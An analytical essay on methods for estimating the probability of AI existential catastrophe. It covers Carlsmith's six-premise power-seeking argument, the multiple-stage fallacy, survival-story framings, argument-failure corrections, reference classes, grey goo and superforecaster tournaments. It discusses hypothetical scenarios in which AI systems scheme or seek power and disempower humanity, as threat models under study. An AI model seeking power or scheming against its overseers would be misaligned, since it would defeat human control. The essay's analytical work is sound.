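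Belrose and Pope give spontaneous scheming a very low probability, perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments isn't enough to justify that figure, because refuting a counting argument removes one reason to expect schemers without providing a reason to expect honest models. The figure has to depend on their argument in the rest of the essay that networks don't contain the kind of separate, swappable goal assumed in the scheming story.

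## Estimating the steps and allowing for a faulty argument

Counting possible goals doesn't give a usable probability, so anyone who wants one needs another method. A common one is to put a scenario's premises in order and estimate each on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability that every premise is true. For three premises:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

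A commuter who has an 80% chance of catching the early train and, once on it, a 50% chance of finding a seat has a 40% chance of doing both.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) gave an early example of the method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he estimated the probability of every step in a complete argument for catastrophe. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His argument is a version of the takeover scenario with a deadline of 2070, which he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

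The argument is about what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people. The table gives his estimate for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, alongside higher estimates invented for comparison.

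| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Invented | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% | 60% | 43% |
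| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% | 80% | 35% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 21% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 20% |

The two estimates of 40% lower his total the most. On the third premise, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that won't seek power in the circumstances it encounters, and he was much less sure how hard that would be. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deployed a system. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, which is far short of everyone permanently losing power.

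None of the invented estimates is more than 20 percentage points above Carlsmith's, but their product is almost four times his because the increases multiply. The first estimate is 1.23 times his, the second 1.125 times, the third 1.5 times, and so on. Two people could find each other's estimates reasonable at every step and still reach totals of 5% and 20%.

Carlsmith tested this by putting in the lowest and highest values he thought defensible. The total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. So it would be a mistake to quote his 5% as a measurement. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave only the new total, so a reader can't tell which premise he had changed his mind about.

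His figures also predate ChatGPT. Someone who now thinks APS systems are certain to arrive before 2070 would raise the first estimate to 100%, which by itself brings the result to 7.9%. They should probably reconsider the other estimates too. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem, and that reason mostly disappears if the systems arrive in five years.

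Nate Soares and Carlsmith discussed Soares's review of the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares used three conditions instead of six and got about 77%, which means his conditions averaged about 92% each. In an appendix, Carlsmith also reduced his argument to three premises, but gave them 65%, 35% and 20%. That gap is too large to be explained by rounding. Soares agreed that timing matters, and would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

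### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought that even his 77% was too low, because he suspected he had committed what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy is to list many stages leading to an outcome, give each a moderate probability, and multiply until the outcome looks very unlikely. People can make almost any outcome look unlikely this way, including outcomes that later happen.

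The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. At that point, Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

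Arbital concedes that 2% might have been a reasonable estimate in advance, since Trump's success surprised many people. The 25% is harder to defend, because if Trump had won that many early contests, he was clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed in August.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of being a passing fad and a 10% chance of being strong. A passing fad gets through each stage 40% of the time, and a strong candidate 90% of the time. His chance at the first stage is therefore 45%. If he passes four stages, Bayes' rule raises the probability that he is strong from 10% to 74%, and his chance at the fifth stage is 77%. Someone who used 45% for all six stages would put his chance of winning at 0.8%, but in this model it is 5.7%, about seven times higher.

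Someone who knows this rule can still fail to follow it, because imagining that Trump has won four stages doesn't change anyone's mind as much as watching him do it. The same problem affects the fifth premise in Carlsmith's argument. To estimate it, a reader has to imagine a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Conditioning on earlier steps like this can push an estimate either way. People in that world have presumably ignored some warnings, which suggests they will go on failing, but the damage may also have frightened them enough to act.

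People also avoid very high probabilities, partly because they have read that experts are overconfident. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, the character Simplicia supposes that the right probability for some claim is 90%. If someone splits the claim into 24 parts and gives each a seemingly generous 95%, the product is only 29%. Each part would need about 99.6% for the product to reach 90%, and few people would be willing to give a number that high.

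Finally, people treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never faced Silver's sixth stage. Carlsmith accepts that his six premises have similar gaps, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore regards the product of their probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit.

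### What Silver's mistake shows

Yudkowsky concluded that the whole approach is "a doomed methodology" and that nobody should use it. Silver's explanation supports a weaker conclusion. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he admitted to a big mistake and said that most of it may have come from not using a statistical model. He also pointed out that a single event is weak evidence about whether a probability was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, adds that Silver's team had turned "subjective odds" into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which left too little history for a model.

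In his post-mortem, Silver apparently thought he should have started from 10–12%, according to a reader's question reported in Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Six stages at 70% each would have given about 12%, so underestimating every stage by 20 points is enough to account for the difference, even without any deeper flaw in the method.

Silver didn't stick to his stages, either. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* puts his estimate at about 5% by September 2015, and Morris reports 12 or 13% in early January, before anyone had voted. Four of the six stages still lay ahead, and at 50% each, Trump's chance would have been about 6%. Silver had evidently learned from Trump's survival, as the critics say he should have.

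The blogger Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defended the method. He said that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier steps, that he could see only one realistic route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He granted that it is really hard to imagine having learned that all the earlier steps went well, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he noted that businesses routinely use the same method to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and that it does much better than guessing the final figure directly.

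Those businesses can count how many people drop out at each step, but nobody can do that for an AI takeover. So Kaufman's example shows that the arithmetic works when the inputs are good, which Yudkowsky wouldn't dispute. Kaufman's better point is that two failures, one of them his own disputed case, are too few to show that the method usually misleads.

People also use the name of the fallacy to ignore real conjunctions. One reader who replied to Simplicia's dialogue jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the multiplication rule is false. The reader thinks that people have latched on to the name without looking for the actual mistake. If a scenario needs six things to happen, it still needs them when its author doesn't list them. Carlsmith similarly warns that when an argument has very few premises, it can be hard to see how much is being assumed. So a critic who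 accuses someone of this fallacy should be able to identify the estimate that ignores an earlier step, the probability that was set too low out of caution, or the route that is missing.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* also has an argument for doom that may commit the fallacy. Simplicia's opponent, Doomimir, says that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems become too strong for people to correct, and people can't get all of them right on the first attempt. Simplicia asks whether this is the same trick. If the problems have something in common, a team that solves one has a better chance with the next. The reader who made the joke suggests looking at the team's record. A team that has noticed each problem only after it occurred will probably miss the next one too. If the team has prevented every minor problem, there is somewhat more reason to trust it with a major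 one.

One way to check a breakdown is to redo it with a different number of steps. Carlsmith did this in his appendix and got about 5% again with three premises. He also reworded the premises to say that things would go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This check is weaker than it looks because he had worked with the six premises for so long that he probably knew what answer to expect, as he more or less admits. A friend who has never seen the first version could provide a better check.

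### Listing the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues reverse the breakdown by estimating the chance of each of four ways humanity could survive. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where the first to land heads saves everyone. Each figure below is the chance that one way works if the ways above it have failed. The five people are imaginary.

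| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The science proves too hard | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| People ban the research | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| The systems' goals keep them from destroying us | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| People catch and disable dangerous systems | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
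| **AI destroys humanity** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four ways to avoid destruction a 5% to 25% chance, and report that this person's probability of destruction is between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure seems to be an error, since the chance that all four ways fail is about 32% when each has a 75% chance of failing.

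Cappelen and colleagues conclude from these examples, and from their earlier arguments against each way of surviving, that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that a lower figure requires a lot of confidence. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful would have to believe that alignment or oversight would save us at least 75% of the time in the remaining cases.

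This is less demanding than it sounds. Two ways of surviving with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance of survival between them. Giving each of the four ways about a 53% chance brings the chance that they all fail below 5%, and nobody would call that strong confidence in any of them. The case for a significant risk therefore has to rest on the reasons for thinking each way will fail, not on the multiplication.

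The framing affects the answer because people tend to give low probabilities to anything that sounds speculative. Suppose a reader gives 30% to every speculative claim about AI. If asked about six steps to catastrophe, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If asked about four ways to survive, the same reader, with no new information about AI, gives each a 70% chance of failing and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

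Cappelen and colleagues count it as an advantage that their list puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk. It's fair to ask doubters how they expect things to go well, since they also have a view of the future. But a list of survival stories assumes destruction if none of them happens, just as a list of steps to doom assumes survival if any step fails, and neither arrangement is evidence about AI. Readers can correct for this by answering both sets of questions and comparing the results. A reader who gives each of the first two ways of surviving a 30% chance has implied a 49% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful. If the same reader directly estimates that chance at 30%, one of the answers has to change.

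Framing can also make a disagreement look bigger. The strong optimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times less likely than the pessimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but those chances are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.

The moderate optimist's 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5% cover different risks over different periods, so their closeness doesn't show that the two methods agree. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as well as extinction, including when terrorists misuse AI. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and covers only misaligned systems that seek power. The length of time matters a great deal. If AI had, say, a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance would be about 5% over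 50 years and 63% over a thousand. This is one reason Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can save us for long, although the total would stay much lower if the yearly risk kept falling as people got better at safety.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone can estimate every step carefully and still have the wrong steps. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. They write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound:

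$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

This is an average of two probabilities, one for the case where the argument is sound and one for the case where it isn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

In their example, a report concludes that some catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and gives it a one in a thousand chance in that case. The first part of the formula, which covers a sound argument, comes to just under one in a billion. The second part, which covers a flawed one, is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of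 it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is an optimistic figure for serious flaws. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do, and many flawed papers never reach that point. An argument can fail in its calculations, in its model of the situation, or in the theory behind the model:

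- In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.
- In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He couldn't allow for the heat from radioactivity, because nobody had discovered it yet.

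Better arithmetic would not have helped Kelvin, and he had no way to see what he was missing. Arguments about superintelligence depend on theories that people have tested far less than the physics of Kelvin's day, so a reader should expect them to fail much more often than one time in a thousand.

### The collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which would still hold if the ones before it failed. First, several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. In that case, the ones cosmic rays make in nature would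 be as dangerous as the collider's, and those haven't destroyed the Earth. Third, even stable black holes without a charge would either take longer than the Earth's remaining lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues admired this structure, because independent arguments leave less room for an undetected flaw. They then asked how reliable the whole case would need to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the sake of the physics, the probability of disaster had to stay below 1,000 in 6.5 billion, or about 0.000015%. If the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given such a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They called it overly bold to assume a figure that low without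 further argument. They stressed that their numbers were only illustrations, and they didn't claim that the collider was dangerous.

An earlier case gives some support to both sides. Before an American collider opened, physicists put the risk that it would produce a destructive form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, far more than the risk they had calculated. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets don't. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they concluded that the risk was less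 than one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion still held.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove beyond doubt that, for example, dropping a pencil won't end the world. There is no known way for a pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and readers should accept a reported probability as stated, a report of one in a billion should still become about one in ten million.

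### A confident prediction of doom

Doubt about an argument raises very low probabilities and lowers very high ones. Suppose someone has an argument that makes extinction 99% likely if it is sound. On reflection, they think there is a 60% chance that it is sound, and they would give extinction 5% if it weren't. All three numbers are invented. The result is:

$$0.99 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.614$$

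That is about 61%, which is still alarming but leaves more than one chance in three that people survive. To stay above 95%, this person would have to be at least 96% sure that the argument is sound, and very few arguments about technology that doesn't exist yet deserve that much trust.

The same adjustment applies to a confident sceptic. If an argument for safety implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the other two numbers stay the same, the adjusted estimate is about 2%, twenty times the original figure. Both people end up with less extreme views but still disagree widely.

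Before using the formula, a reader should check whether an author has already allowed for being wrong, to avoid correcting twice. Carlsmith tried to include some general doubts in his estimates. He thought his whole picture seemed like "a very specific way things could go", and he noticed that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. His estimates are also moderate, so the correction would change them less than extreme ones. Suppose his breakdown has a 70% chance of being sound, and 5% is the right estimate if it is. A fallback of 10% then gives 6.5% overall, and a fallback of 2% gives 4.1%.

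### Why the fallback is hard to estimate

The fallback, P(X | not A), is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. An argument for doom gives reasons to expect doom if it's right, but no information about how likely doom is if it's wrong. Ord and colleagues write that, for the collider, few people would dispute "that we really have very little idea" what value to use.

Part of the difficulty is that "not A" covers many different failures. The argument for doom might fail because AI never becomes powerful enough, in which case extinction by AI is hardly possible. Or AI might become that powerful, but the argument is wrong about the goals training produces, which would leave some danger. If these two failures are equally likely, and the chance of extinction is 0% in the first case and 10% in the second, the average is the 5% used above. Anyone who disagrees can say which failure they would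 weight differently. The author might also give a bad reason for a step that is true anyway, in which case extinction could be nearly as likely as the author said.

The fallback, meaning the probability of extinction if the argument is faulty, should be neither zero nor 99%. A critic who finds a hole in the argument and then treats extinction as impossible has set it at zero, although some of these failures leave a real danger. A believer who drops an argument and is still 99% confident has set the fallback at 99%, which means the argument never affected their confidence.

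The fallback makes a larger proportional difference to the sceptic's estimate than to that of the believer in doom. Raising it from 5% to 50% takes the believer from 61% to 79% and the sceptic from 2% to 20%, because nearly all of the sceptic's remaining risk comes from the case where the argument for safety fails. A sceptic who wants to defend a very low number would therefore gain more from finding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions than from refining the first.

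The fallback probability also has to rest on something other than the argument in question, such as separate arguments or the record of comparable cases. It shouldn't simply be the probability one had before hearing the argument, because the argument's failure is evidence too. If capable people have spent twenty years building the best case for doom and it turns out to be flawed, doom should seem a little less likely than it did before they started. The same goes for the best case for safety.

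## Comparing the estimate with base rates and forecasters

Comparable cases can provide an estimate that doesn't depend on whether the argument for a scenario is sound. A base rate is how often something has happened in a group of past cases, called the reference class. For example, an insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers have crashed, without a theory about that particular driver. Forecasts from people with a good record of prediction provide another outside check. Both checks work much less well for AI than for car insurance, but they can expose assumptions that are easy to miss in a step-by-step estimate.

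### Choosing a reference class

Every event belongs to many classes. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit would also be a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote him in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They answer that a base rate is reliable only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the one behind the new case. An insurer's estimate might shift by about 20% with a different set of past drivers, which insurers can accept.

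The base rate for AI killing everyone can be close to 0% or close to 100%, depending on which past events AI is compared with. Scott Alexander gives an example of each in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which gives a base rate of about 0%. But a human-like species has also given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and by his account the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, so the base rate is about 100%. LessWrong users call arguing back and forth over which comparison to use "reference class tennis".

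An old rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace replaces the 0% and 100% with something less absolute. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* cases, and we knew nothing about its frequency beforehand, the probability that it happens in the next case is:

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rate is 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. Suppose a reader thinks AI is 90% likely to behave like an ordinary invention and 10% likely to behave like a new species. Averaging the two rates with those weights gives about 10%. If the weights are 99% and 1%, the average falls to about 2%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the weights, and we can't get those from history because they depend on what AI is like.

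According to Alexander, LessWrong's users conclude that the only way to win this game is not to play. That seems too quick, since comparing the classes has at least shown where the disagreement is. Still, a reader should choose several classes before looking up their rates, because anyone who looks up the rates first will be tempted to pick the class that gives the answer they already had. The reader should choose the classes by asking what would cause the outcome.

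### Doom predictions, inventions and species

People who doubt AI scenarios often group them with other predictions that technology will destroy civilisation. Palladium traces the first popular one to the years after the First World War, when thinkers across the West feared that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. Later generations expected nuclear war, overpopulation or pollution to do it. None of these has ended civilisation, so the fact that many intelligent people expect a disaster is poor evidence that it will come.

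But this record is hard to turn into a number. Many of the predictions had no date and named no particular weapon, and some people presented the end of civilisation as something they could still prevent. Fears after the First World War helped produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warship building. If a warning makes people act and the disaster doesn't happen, the prediction counts as a failure even though the warning may have been right. Some forecasters also got a good deal right, including the bombing of cities, though they greatly overestimated what it would achieve.

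Alexander raises another objection in an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). If something will happen at an unknown point, a cautious person will warn of it too early, probably several times. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an experimental drug, which turns out to do no harm. The patient then raises the dose by 100 mg at a time, the doctor objects each time, and the sixth dose is fatal. Five of the six warnings were false, but the patient would have been foolish to conclude that the sixth had a one in six chance of being right, because the dose was higher each time. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether each generation of systems is more dangerous than the last. The argument doesn't cover successive warnings about unrelated dangers, such as famine and then nuclear winter.

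The class of new technologies makes AI look safe partly because most of its members, such as the zip and the tin opener, could never have killed everyone. A fairer class would contain only technologies that could kill many millions of people quickly, such as nuclear weapons and engineered germs. But that class has perhaps three members, and Laplace's rule gives 1/5 for the next one, which mostly reflects how little data there is. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far doesn't help either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the count would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe present systems and not the future ones people fear.

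The reference class of more capable species meeting less capable ones has the opposite fault, because the examples people choose are usually extinctions. Humans helped wipe out large mammals on most continents, but they have always lived alongside rats, crows and mosquitoes, and have failed to get rid of the ones they most wanted to. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten observes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but would still find it hard to wipe them out.

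Alexander's dozen cases are doubtful as well. Some of those species evolved into their successors rather than being killed by them, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. More importantly, no earlier species designed its successor, trained it or chose which version to keep. The cases still give a serious reason for concern, because humans drove many animals to extinction without hating them, by hunting them or taking over their land. This supports the idea that a much more capable rival is dangerous when it wants the same resources, but it doesn't show whether AI systems will be rivals.

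### A record that only survivors can see

Unlike a car crash, human extinction leaves nobody to observe it, so humanity could never find an earlier extinction in its own record. Tegmark and Bostrom found that the safety case for an American collider overlooked this, and the same problem affects any base rate that counts how often humanity has survived.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two kinds of world, and people in both develop ten dangerous technologies. In the safe kind, each technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone, so about 90% of worlds survive all ten. In the dangerous kind, each has a 20% chance, so only about 11% survive. Survivors in both kinds see the same record of ten dangerous technologies and no extinction.

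Philosophers disagree about what these people should conclude. On one view, they would see a perfect record whichever kind of world they lived in, so the record is not evidence of which kind it is. On another, their survival is itself evidence, and because it was about eight times as probable in a safe world, they should become more confident that they live in one. A reader who takes the first view should get almost no comfort from the hundred harmless inventions.

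Counting events that leave witnesses mostly avoids this problem. If a plague had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could have recorded it. People can also study the extinction of other animals, which is one advantage of using species as the reference class, though that class has faults.

### Grey goo

One failed prediction came from an expert who later revised it in public. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom. The cheap way to make many of them would be to have them copy themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth within two days, but added that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

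Self-replicating machines would not run out of material so soon if they could feed on living things. Drexler imagined artificial bacteria, tougher than real ones, that spread on the wind like pollen and turned the biosphere to dust within days. He reported that people in the field called this the grey goo problem. In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought it to a wide audience in a Wired article proposing that scientists give up some lines of research.

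The scenario requires that such machines are possible, that people build ones that copy themselves, that some of these can live on natural materials, that they escape, and that they spread faster than anyone can stop them. Critics disputed different premises. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that the machines were impossible because their "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat and too sticky to place other atoms precisely. Robert Freitas, who took the machines seriously, had calculated in 2000 that a fast outbreak would give off a great deal of heat. Replicators that kept the warming to about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere, which might give people time to notice and respond.

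Drexler himself revised the premise that people would build machines that copy themselves. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that useful production doesn't need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could hold the tiny machines in fixed positions and supply them with prepared chemicals. The machines couldn't move about, eat plants or evolve. Phoenix and Drexler thought someone could still build grey goo, though with great difficulty and for little reward, and that governments should ban anything like it. But they were more worried about new weapons, which would be easier to make and which armies would pay for.

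The weak premise in the grey goo scenario was about what builders would want, not the arithmetic of doubling, and it attracted much less attention than the goo. This is a good reason to look for similar premises in AI scenarios. Drexler challenged one himself in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services with limited tasks rather than a single agent with its own goals. On this point, though, the comparison starts to favour those who worry about AI, because almost nobody had a reason to build a replicator that could live in the wild, whereas customers want AI agents that work with little supervision, and companies already sell them.

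Grey goo is weaker evidence about whether such scenarios come true. Nobody has built the machines Drexler described, so no one knows what they would have done. Anyone who predicted that grey goo would have destroyed us by now was wrong, but most of the warnings were conditional on someone building the machines. It is also only one case, and people cite it because it ended well.

### The persuasion tournament

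Readers can consult people who are good at forecasting from past cases instead of counting the cases themselves. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers estimated the chances of various disasters. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics.

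Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasons. They could win money for accuracy and for explanations that helped others. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction in 2100, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring judgment, and the two groups would converge.

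The AI experts and superforecasters did not converge on AI risk. When the institute published the results in July 2023, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves: a quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters.

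Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other by much in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing clues about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will ever prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. The stalemate may also have persisted partly because many of the experts had presumably heard the main arguments before, and hearing an argument again shouldn't change anyone's mind.

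The institute then brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, chosen because they disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes their eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group, so neither group represents experts in general. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours, and their median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

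Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

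These numbers reflected a disagreement about reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Even after weeks on the details, participants were still largely trading reference classes, the exchange Alexander compares to tennis.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

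By 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it checked the forecasts against them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI. The first three rows are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
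| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so the true figure is much smaller. The figure also concerns only how fast AI improves, not whether it kills anyone.

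The experts did worse than the superforecasters where change was slow. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, which suggests that the experts didn't have better judgment in general. They tended to expect fast change, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for green technology.

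Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two crude formulas, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That is a reason to prefer a group's median to any one famous person's estimate, though a median can't remove a mistake that most of the group shares.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. The outcome will give some evidence of which group judged the speed of AI progress better, but estimating a probability of extinction from it would require further premises about what AGI would do.

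### What a good short-range record proves

The most accurate forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction. When the institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about long-range risks, it found correlations close to zero, meaning the best forecasters were about as worried as the worst.

Skill should carry over from one question to another if both call for the same knowledge and habits. Someone who is good at predicting test scores two years ahead is probably worth listening to about scores four years ahead. The connection between that skill and predicting extinction is much looser. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what we would think if an expert at calling elections announced, without giving any evidence, that aliens would land within a year. The expert's record on elections would hardly change how likely we thought a landing was.

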